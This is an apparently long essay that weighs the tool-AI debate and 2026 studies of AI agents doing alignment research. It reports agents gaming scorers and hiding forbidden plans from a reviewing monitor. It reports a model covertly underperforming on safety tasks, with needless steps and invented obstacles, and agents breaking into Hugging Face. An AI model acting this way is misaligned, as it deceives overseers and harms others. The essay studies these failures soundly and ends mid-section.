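Two days later Tallinn combined the first three conditions into one claim and suggested that Karnofsky gave it a probability of at least 99 percent. Tallinn himself put it below 10 percent, simply because so many things had to be true together, and probably below 1 percent after considering other evidence.

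If the three conditions were independent and each had a 46 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be just under 10 percent. For that chance to reach 99 percent, each condition would need a chance of about 99.7 percent. But the conditions are probably not independent. Developers who choose a reporting design out of caution are less likely to turn it into something else, so the chance that all three hold may be well above the product of their separate chances.

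Karnofsky said that Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He also objected that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long string of conditions. He thought that SIAI's work, instead, would be useful only if many questionable things were all true. His objection is a fair reply to an estimate based only on counting conditions, but it gives no reason to believe the conditions are true.

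The disagreement about the reporting AGI matters even to someone who shares Karnofsky's confidence in narrow AI. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that narrow AI makes SIAI's theory moot or that the theory's concepts turn out to be wrong. In the remaining 10 percent, the theory may still matter unless the first AGI only reports and meets Tallinn's other conditions. If that is 99 percent likely, the theory has a 0.1 percent chance of mattering. If it is 10 percent likely, which is Tallinn's more generous estimate, the chance is 9 percent. A donor might well treat those two figures differently.

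### The dispute over tool AI

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky called an AI that only reports its results a "tool" and complained that SIAI had ignored the idea. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest, but the tool then displays the result while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. He distinguished this from an AI locked in a box against its will, because a tool has no will and no reason to trick anybody. People could also use a tool-AGI to test a scoring rule by experiment before giving it to an agent. He thought this would be so helpful that it would make earlier Friendliness theory moot.

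Karnofsky considered several ways a tool might still become an agent. If people wanted it to improve itself, they could run it for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving them with a better tool. If it lacked data, it could report what was missing, and people could decide whether to collect it. Developers might also build an agent to outpace their rivals, and he applied the same argument to them as to greedy users.

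In his reply later that year, Yudkowsky criticized the program itself, because no computer can go through all possible actions. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10^20 versions, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. A planner has to search selectively, so its suggestions depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

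Yudkowsky also doubted that prediction was one simple procedure that researchers could copy from the brain. He pointed out that people needed years of mathematical research, and new programs running on a cluster of computers, before they could solve every position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A machine that planned better than humanity would need to be able to do original research and write its own programs. A process that invents and runs new programs is much harder to vouch for than the straightforward calculation Karnofsky had described for the prediction step.

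The last step, in which the program explains its plan to the user, is also difficult. A chess computer's reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which no user can follow. If the builders require plans that people can understand, they have to define a good explanation. The program can also fail at this step without having deception as a goal. If it chooses whatever report will prove most accurate, it may favour forecasts that come true because people believe them. For example, a patient who hears that treatment is hopeless may stop the treatment and die. If the program instead chooses the report that leads to the best outcome, it may choose a false one.

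Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate their memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many errors how to keep such programs from making a mess, but they still surprised him.

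These replies give reason to doubt that a tool would be safe without the expertise SIAI was trying to build, or that people would leave it as a tool once it worked. They don't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and Yudkowsky left open whether a tool might be the best design.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made a much fuller case that useful AI would come first. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research, instead of as a single mind. His example was a translation system that might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, but would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and would stop when it had finished.

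Drexler's account helps explain how Karnofsky's philosopher AI could be superhuman and still narrow, because it requires limits on a system's task but not on its knowledge. A system built to answer philosophical questions could know about every other subject and still have only the task of answering those questions.

Drexler also explained how AI could improve very quickly without any machine rewriting itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training methods, building tests and laying out chips. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and every advance speeds up the next. The resulting collection of AI services includes one that develops new services, so the collection can be as general as an AGI even though no single service is. An agent that transforms itself would be harder to build and would offer its builders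 little that the services didn't already provide. Drexler therefore expected high-level services before AGI agents, and argued that AI-based security services could keep such agents under control when they arrived.

If AI develops this way, people get the useful period that both of Karnofsky's routes need. But Drexler warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors, and that familiar risks such as criminal misuse might arrive sooner than expected. He accepted that people would want systems that plan and act in the world, but claimed that the most dangerous kind of agent would be optional. Whether people would do without it depended on how much they stood to gain from it.

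### General models run as agents

The AI systems that now do research are general models, not a succession of superhuman specialists in fields such as philosophy and engineering. A company trains one model on an enormous range of text, trains it further on many kinds of task, and then sells it for many purposes. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic use to automate parts of their own research also write software, answer questions about medicine and find security flaws.

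This history counts against Karnofsky's argument that builders would have to understand intelligence before they could create a general system. Developers trained their models on human writing and a great many separate tasks, and got broad abilities without a perfect simulation of the world. The developers still can't fully explain how the models work.

It also supports Tallinn's point about the master program. A language model by itself only produces text, which a person can read as advice. The same model becomes part of an agent when another program carries out the text as a command, returns the result and asks for the next step. Companies now sell this arrangement as an ordinary product and train models specifically for it. Karnofsky had expected people to connect a reporting system to the world only when they were very confident it was safe. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was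 testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Drexler's forecast has been somewhat more accurate. Companies develop AI and then release fixed versions of it, customers mostly give it bounded tasks, and the models speed up research by helping with many separate parts of it. But one general model now provides services that he expected from separate systems. Useful and dangerous abilities therefore tend to arrive together, since a model that can find security flaws can help people either repair or exploit them.

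Even so, Karnofsky was partly right about the order. AI already gives people substantial help with research, and no AI has overpowered them. But they can't count on the helpful systems being too narrow to be dangerous. How long this period lasts now depends on how quickly general models improve and how well people can restrict what those models do.

### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) is the most careful recent account of a period when AI is useful but not yet dangerous. It considers three abilities that people could use AI labour to strengthen. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, and the most prominent way to strengthen it is to have AI do alignment research. Risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous a step in AI development would be, and AI could run tests and make forecasts for this purpose. Capability restraint is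 the ability to hold back when a step is too dangerous. AI might help rivals negotiate agreements to do so and verify that each side keeps them.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe at its present level to strengthen the three abilities, which lets them safely use more capable AI to strengthen those abilities further. Unless the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capabilities loop, the most capable AI systems soon pass the level that people know how to make safe.

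He calls the useful period a "sweet spot". During it, AI is capable enough to improve the three abilities radically, if people can get it to use its full ability for that purpose, but has no way of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions extend the period, and AI can help to develop them. AI may also become useful for some tasks sooner than for others. For instance, it might be able to help rivals negotiate before it can do good alignment research.

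Suppose, hypothetically, that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and that AI can overpower people once it can complete tasks eight times as long as it could when it first became decisively useful. AI would then be decisively useful but unable to overpower people for three doublings, or one year. If AI speeds up capability research so that each doubling after the first takes three quarters as long as the one before, this period shrinks to 9.25 months.

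Suppose people improve their precautions so much that AI must complete tasks twice as long as before to become dangerous. At a steady pace, this adds four months to the period, but if the doublings are accelerating, it adds only about seven weeks. A three-month pause during the period adds three months in both cases, while one before the period begins only postpones it.

Carlsmith gives a similar reason for concentrating restraint within the useful period: people can then use the extra time for AI-driven safety work. However, he doubts that people have a fixed amount of restraint that they should save for later. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving people practice at coordinating. He also thinks people have good reason to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last second.

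Carlsmith discusses several ways the period might never come or people could miss it. AI might already be able to disempower humanity by the time it can help much with safety. Capabilities might advance so fast that the period ends before anyone can use it. Or people might have plenty of time but fail to get good safety work out of the systems, perhaps because they can't tell good work from bad or because the systems deliberately do it badly. He also worries that people may start too early, on work they could have done far more efficiently with slightly better AI, which is Karnofsky's rule about waiting applied to months instead of decades.

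Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argue that people must solve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI to help solve it. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders were more pessimistic still, and thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting the technical problem. If MIRI's leaders are right, Karnofsky's research route fails because AI can't safely provide the help it requires. But SIAI's 2011 programme, in which unenhanced people tried to work out the theory in advance, would probably fail too.

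Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up now on using AI for safety, because a long global pause would be so hard to achieve. That difficulty doesn't make success likely, however. If alignment research still depends on human labour while capability research does not, he expects AI to fairly quickly become too capable to control, unless people hold back its development for a long time.

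### Whether the safety loop gets its share

Capability research may be easier to automate because its results are easier to measure. A company can test whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model better at programming, and eventually it can look at its revenue. If a method fails, the company can try another. Researchers can measure some alignment work in the same way, such as how often a monitoring system catches bad behaviour they have planted. But they can't use trial and error to find out whether a method will restrain an AI capable of overpowering them. Before such an AI exists, they have to rely partly on human judgement, which may miss mistakes.

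This is a problem for the research route in particular. If AI improves fastest where people can easily check its answers, a superhuman programmer will probably come well before the superhuman philosopher that Karnofsky imagined. The programmer can speed up capability research immediately, before there is a philosopher to work on SIAI's questions.

Carlsmith accepts that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. But he argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments help people judge the results, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at ordinary science. Such AI would help with experimental work on existing models, but much less with questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle.

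Companies also have to assign AI labour to safety. Suppose a company devotes 10 percent of its research effort to safety, and AI then multiplies its total effort by ten. If safety's share falls to 1 percent, the company does the same amount of safety research as before and eleven times as much other research. A company could therefore say that AI helps its safety research and still fall further behind on safety.

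In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's goal, as Carlsmith quotes it, was to "build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would then do the work on a large scale. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is evidence that a company's public pledge may not protect such research from competing demands. It is not evidence against automated alignment research itself, because the team was dissolved long before anyone could tell whether its plan would work.

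Events in 2026 are better evidence that companies will sometimes slow down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States would not slow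 down.

These pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI's followed incidents with its own agents. A pause of a few weeks is also short compared with the year in the example above, and a company that stops alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Still, in 2011 neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn discussed whether leading developers might stop training for safety reasons while their systems were still below AGI.

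A pause can also delay the safety research it is meant to make time for. OpenAI's September announcement covered both training its most capable models and running them with tools, which models need to carry out experiments. Unless the company made exceptions, the systems best able to do safety research as agents had to stop. Carlsmith similarly notes that the longer people hold back more capable AI, the longer the safety loop goes without its help.

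## What AI systems have done in alignment research so far

By 2026 AI agents were doing some alignment research, so people could begin to check the research route against results. Researchers at Anthropic use the term automated alignment researcher for an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. Such agents have beaten human researchers on problems where a computer can score each attempt, but they have done much worse on questions where somebody has to judge how good the answer is.

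*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that automates the repair of a model's bad behaviour, starting from one example of it. The agent guesses what kinds of request bring out the behaviour, then writes harmful requests of each kind and harmless ones that look similar. It then searches for the mix of training examples that removes the fault without making the model refuse harmless requests. One of the faults was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. On a public sycophancy test, the failure rate of a small open model called Qwen fell from 68 to 42 percent, and its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The gain was much smaller on another model, Llama 3.1, because the agent had to use 85 percent of the training data to stop the model from forgetting other skills. People had laid out A3's steps in advance, so the agent chose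 data and settings more than methods.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which the agents chose their own methods. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Jan Leike, a co-author, had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team.

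The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the student had four billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student's best score, reached after training on correct answers, is 80 percent. If the student scores 75 percent after training with only the teacher's help, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

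Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

If the two human researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800. So the agents recovered four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the agents, because the people were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

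Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples where the teacher's answers best matched how the student already grouped similar examples. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the teacher was wrong about each kind of example, used this estimate and the student's initial predictions to correct the teacher's answers, and trained the student on the corrected answers.

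Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internal workings or changing the weight of different examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these hints soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance, because it stopped the agents from running a small test of an idea before committing to it.

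The methods transferred unevenly. When the researchers applied the best one to new tasks, changing its settings but not its design, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking computer code. The second method they tried recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. They also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the model improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspected that they had set up the trial badly and didn't think the idea itself had failed. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the test doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do on a commercial model.

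The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct answer from the change in score. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

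The researchers disqualified such entries. A milder problem is that the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them try many random starting conditions and keep the luckiest result. The 0.94 in mathematics is therefore probably better evidence than the 0.97 that the best method's success was not just luck.

### Ten known failures

The largest study so far appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks, or standard tests, already measured. For each kind, four other AI agents first surveyed the published research. A team of five agents then repeated the following steps:

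1. An agent reads the survey and the scores of everything the team has tried so far.
2. It chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it, before seeing any result.
3. Another AI system reads the code. It rejects the method if the code uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model or doesn't match the paper.
4. The approved program trains the target model, an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor.
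5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the whole team.

Each team continued for up to 48 hours, or until its results stopped improving.

A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement it achieves. If a model scores 0.40 before training and 0.85 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, it has gained 0.45 out of a possible 0.60, so the method scores 0.75. Each team had three to five benchmarks for its failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the method's scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.05 have a geometric mean of 0.28, whereas their ordinary average is 0.47. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. If a method fails to improve the model on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

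The agents made progress on all ten failures, but much more on some than on others.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
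| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that somebody has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
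| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods the researchers then chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to draw out bad behaviour in another, and found improvement on almost every failure. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to new tests.

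OpenAI also uses AI agents to elicit misbehaviour from its models. Its *How we measure alignment* describes all such evaluations as proxies, since nobody can test a model in every possible situation.

The check for lost abilities could detect only large losses. The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but the tests were so small that a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to rule out chance. The appendix by Chen and colleagues reports that instruction-following fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet these methods passed. The check prevented a collapse, but a user might well notice a smaller loss.

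The agents cheated less successfully than in April. The researchers' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in others agents had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed it. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

Another experiment is closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri test covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve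 the score on this same test, which doesn't measure the many other ways a model can misbehave. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

### How the human ideas compared

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Anthropic's team then implemented and tested it.

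The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For jailbreaks, it closed 67 percent of the gap, compared with 10 percent for the human idea. For sycophancy, the figures were 26 and 12 percent. A team of agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea. At about $4 an hour per agent, the team cost $128, while a researcher who took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the processors used to train the models or of preparing the benchmarks.

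The agents made most of their progress by seeing how their ideas scored and trying again. The people could not do this, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

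The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would typically be about 13 points above the true value. Under that assumption, selecting the best score could account for most of the 14-point difference on sycophancy, but not for differences as large as the one on jailbreaks. The hidden benchmarks don't have this bias, because they weren't used to choose the top method.

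The study's best-known figure should be read with similar care. Anthropic's summary says that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. The agents' number is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the human number is an average of all six human ideas, good and bad. The same summary puts Claude's best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

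Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either. Thirty runs that each began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In April, vague hints from people had made a large difference, mainly by keeping the agents from all doing the same thing. By August the agents began with a survey of the literature, which may have made the hints less necessary.

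Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find. They limit this claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure, in contrast to hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

### Two research questions without a score

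Much research has no benchmark score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on each question could judge the results.

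One question was about the personas language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use, additional money for experiments and full internet access. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1. They called the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and the writing almost impenetrable, but found a few minor results interesting.

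The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good and resembled the original authors' early ideas.

The agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly when problems appeared. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

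The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. It is therefore unclear whether better AI reviewers could train better AI researchers.

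More time or money would probably not have changed the result, because both agents left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found better data but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team disclosed that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

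Still, the same model outdid experienced researchers in one study and failed badly in the other, so its general ability can't explain the difference. The agents in the August study learned after every half-hour of training whether a change had helped, and each team could try well over a hundred methods. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions had to decide for themselves whether an experiment fairly tested an idea, and they were bad at it.

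### How much faster research has become

AI companies also measure how much their own researchers rely on AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was judging this by its own metrics.

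The company's figures give some idea of how independent the intern is. AI agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This counts all running time, including time spent on work that comes to nothing. Experiments per active researcher reached a record that month, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold up the rest. The figures also cover its whole research organisation, so they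 don't measure how much of the gain went to alignment.

Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks, a figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. As of September 2026, the company had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The earlier 30-year example of the case for waiting assumed that the pace doubles every year.

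That finding may not hold for long. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had amended the filing it must make before selling shares to the public. The company now warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This suggests that Anthropic thinks a large speed-up could be close, although a warning to investors is not a measurement. If one comes, alignment research will benefit only to the extent that it involves the kinds of task that AI speeds up.

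### Weaker work on safety tasks

A finding from OpenAI suggests that AI may help safety research less than it helps other research, even when the tasks are similar. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety tasks, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

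The researchers then built a test with matched coding tasks. They presented some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16 percent when they were presented as capability research. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the difference grew by half. They had not seen this pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

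Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, wrote that there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy. He thought the model might treat safety tasks as suspicious, since they often involve misbehaving AI, but avoid refusing openly. The link to misbehaving AI is a natural guess, but the published test doesn't establish it. Nate Soares of MIRI took the surprise as a sign that developers don't understand their systems and should back off.

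Whatever its cause, this result is a problem for the research route. Karnofsky expected people to use a powerful tool on SIAI's questions and get the tool's best work, but Astra did about three-eighths less work on tasks it believed were for safety. A company could therefore see large gains in its other research and wrongly assume that its safety research was gaining as much.

### Which parts of the 2011 prediction the results support

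Karnofsky was right that better tools would make some safety research very cheap. A full 48-hour run by five agents costs about $960 in AI use at the August rate, and the agents often find a better fix for a known fault than an experienced researcher can propose in a day. Someone whose only useful work had been refining such fixes by hand for years would have good reason to wish they had waited.

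But Karnofsky had predicted that the later team would outdo SIAI's work, and none of these experiments gave an AI SIAI's questions to work on. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) separates alignment experiments from conceptual research, which asks what to aim for and how to achieve or measure it, and from direct work to make a particular system better aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for present AI. The April study automated experiments, and the March and August studies automated both experiments and direct work. SIAI's research was mostly conceptual. The closest evidence on that kind of work comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents lacked the judgement it requires, although their two questions were more experimental than SIAI's.

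The successful agents also depended heavily on earlier human research. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey, which they tried only once, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. People had also written the benchmarks, and human researchers had set out the weak-to-strong problem in an earlier paper. This dependence fits the view that human understanding multiplies what AI can do, but it doesn't vindicate SIAI's theory, because the techniques the agents relied on came mainly from research on language models in the 2020s.

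Karnofsky's argument assumes that a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer did so alone, and the evidence for this is mixed. The experience of OpenAI's researchers fits it well, since they get more done with agents but often have to step in. In the August study, people chose the benchmarks, but the agents then outdid human researchers without further guidance, and adding guidance didn't improve the agents' results. If the same happens on problems where progress is harder to measure, human teams could direct the research for less time than Karnofsky imagined.

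So far nothing has made alignment research unnecessary. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard way of training chatbots from human feedback, and the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises his view of current training. He thinks it produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that no available fix, in the introduction's words, "can yet be counted on to work". This includes fixes for deception, even though the August agents closed 82 percent of the gap on that problem in a model with two billion parameters.

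## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

An AI's answer makes human research unnecessary only if somebody can tell that the answer is right. Suppose Karnofsky's philosopher AI had existed in 2011 and produced a complete theory of how to build a Friendly AI. SIAI could have stopped work if somebody could have shown that the theory was sound. Otherwise its staff would have had to judge the theory, which might have taken much the same research they were already doing.

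People rely on things they don't understand. A patient can take a drug without knowing any chemistry because other people have tested it. Similarly, if the philosopher AI had answered a thousand checkable questions correctly, that would be some reason to trust it on the next one. The reason would be stronger the more closely the next question resembled the earlier ones.

### How each generation of AI would vouch for the next

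The fullest argument that people could be badly misled is in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. In its example, a company has an AI, Agent N, and wants to release a more capable successor, Agent N+1. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align the successor and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the company releases Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the research to AI in each round.

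People have to establish for themselves that the first agent can be trusted. After that, the plan relies on each increase in capability being small enough for the current agents to assess the new one. Each assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge the new agent's research, because the next assessment will depend on that research.

Small risks add up along such a chain. If each of ten assessments had a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a scheming agent, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40 percent. Later assessments might not correct the mistake, since the scheming agent would be helping to carry them out.

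Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the agents doing the research, though not scheming, could produce an assessment of the next agent, Agent N+1, that looks convincing but is wrong. People may then release a misaligned AI in the belief that it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage of the research by an agent. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would then at least know they had failed.

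### Hard-to-supervise tasks

Some research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning they have clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree about the answer. Other tasks are fuzzy, but these can still be easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can state exactly what makes it one. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

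Physicists made this kind of mistake in the 19th century, when they widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to give it up. Science usually recovers from bad judgement because somebody eventually runs an experiment that exposes the error. But settling whether a very powerful AI is safe would mean releasing it and seeing whether it does serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that people can't rely on later corrections here and need to get some judgements right the first time.

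Researchers therefore have to measure stand-ins for safety, such as how honestly a model answers test questions or how a weaker model behaves after they deliberately give it a fault. Deciding what such a result implies for the real system is hard to supervise, and so is choosing which lines of research deserve more effort. At first, people would make most of these decisions and AI agents would do the work that looks easy to check. But even that work requires judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happened.

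The same difficulties apply to checking research done by humans, which complicates using this argument to defend SIAI. A footnote to *Can we safely automate alignment research* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists have spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, and still can't work out which of two honest humans is right. He meant that people would do even worse at judging alien minds that might be lying to them. But if people can't settle that dispute, they would also have had trouble telling whether a theory of Friendliness from SIAI was correct.

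### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

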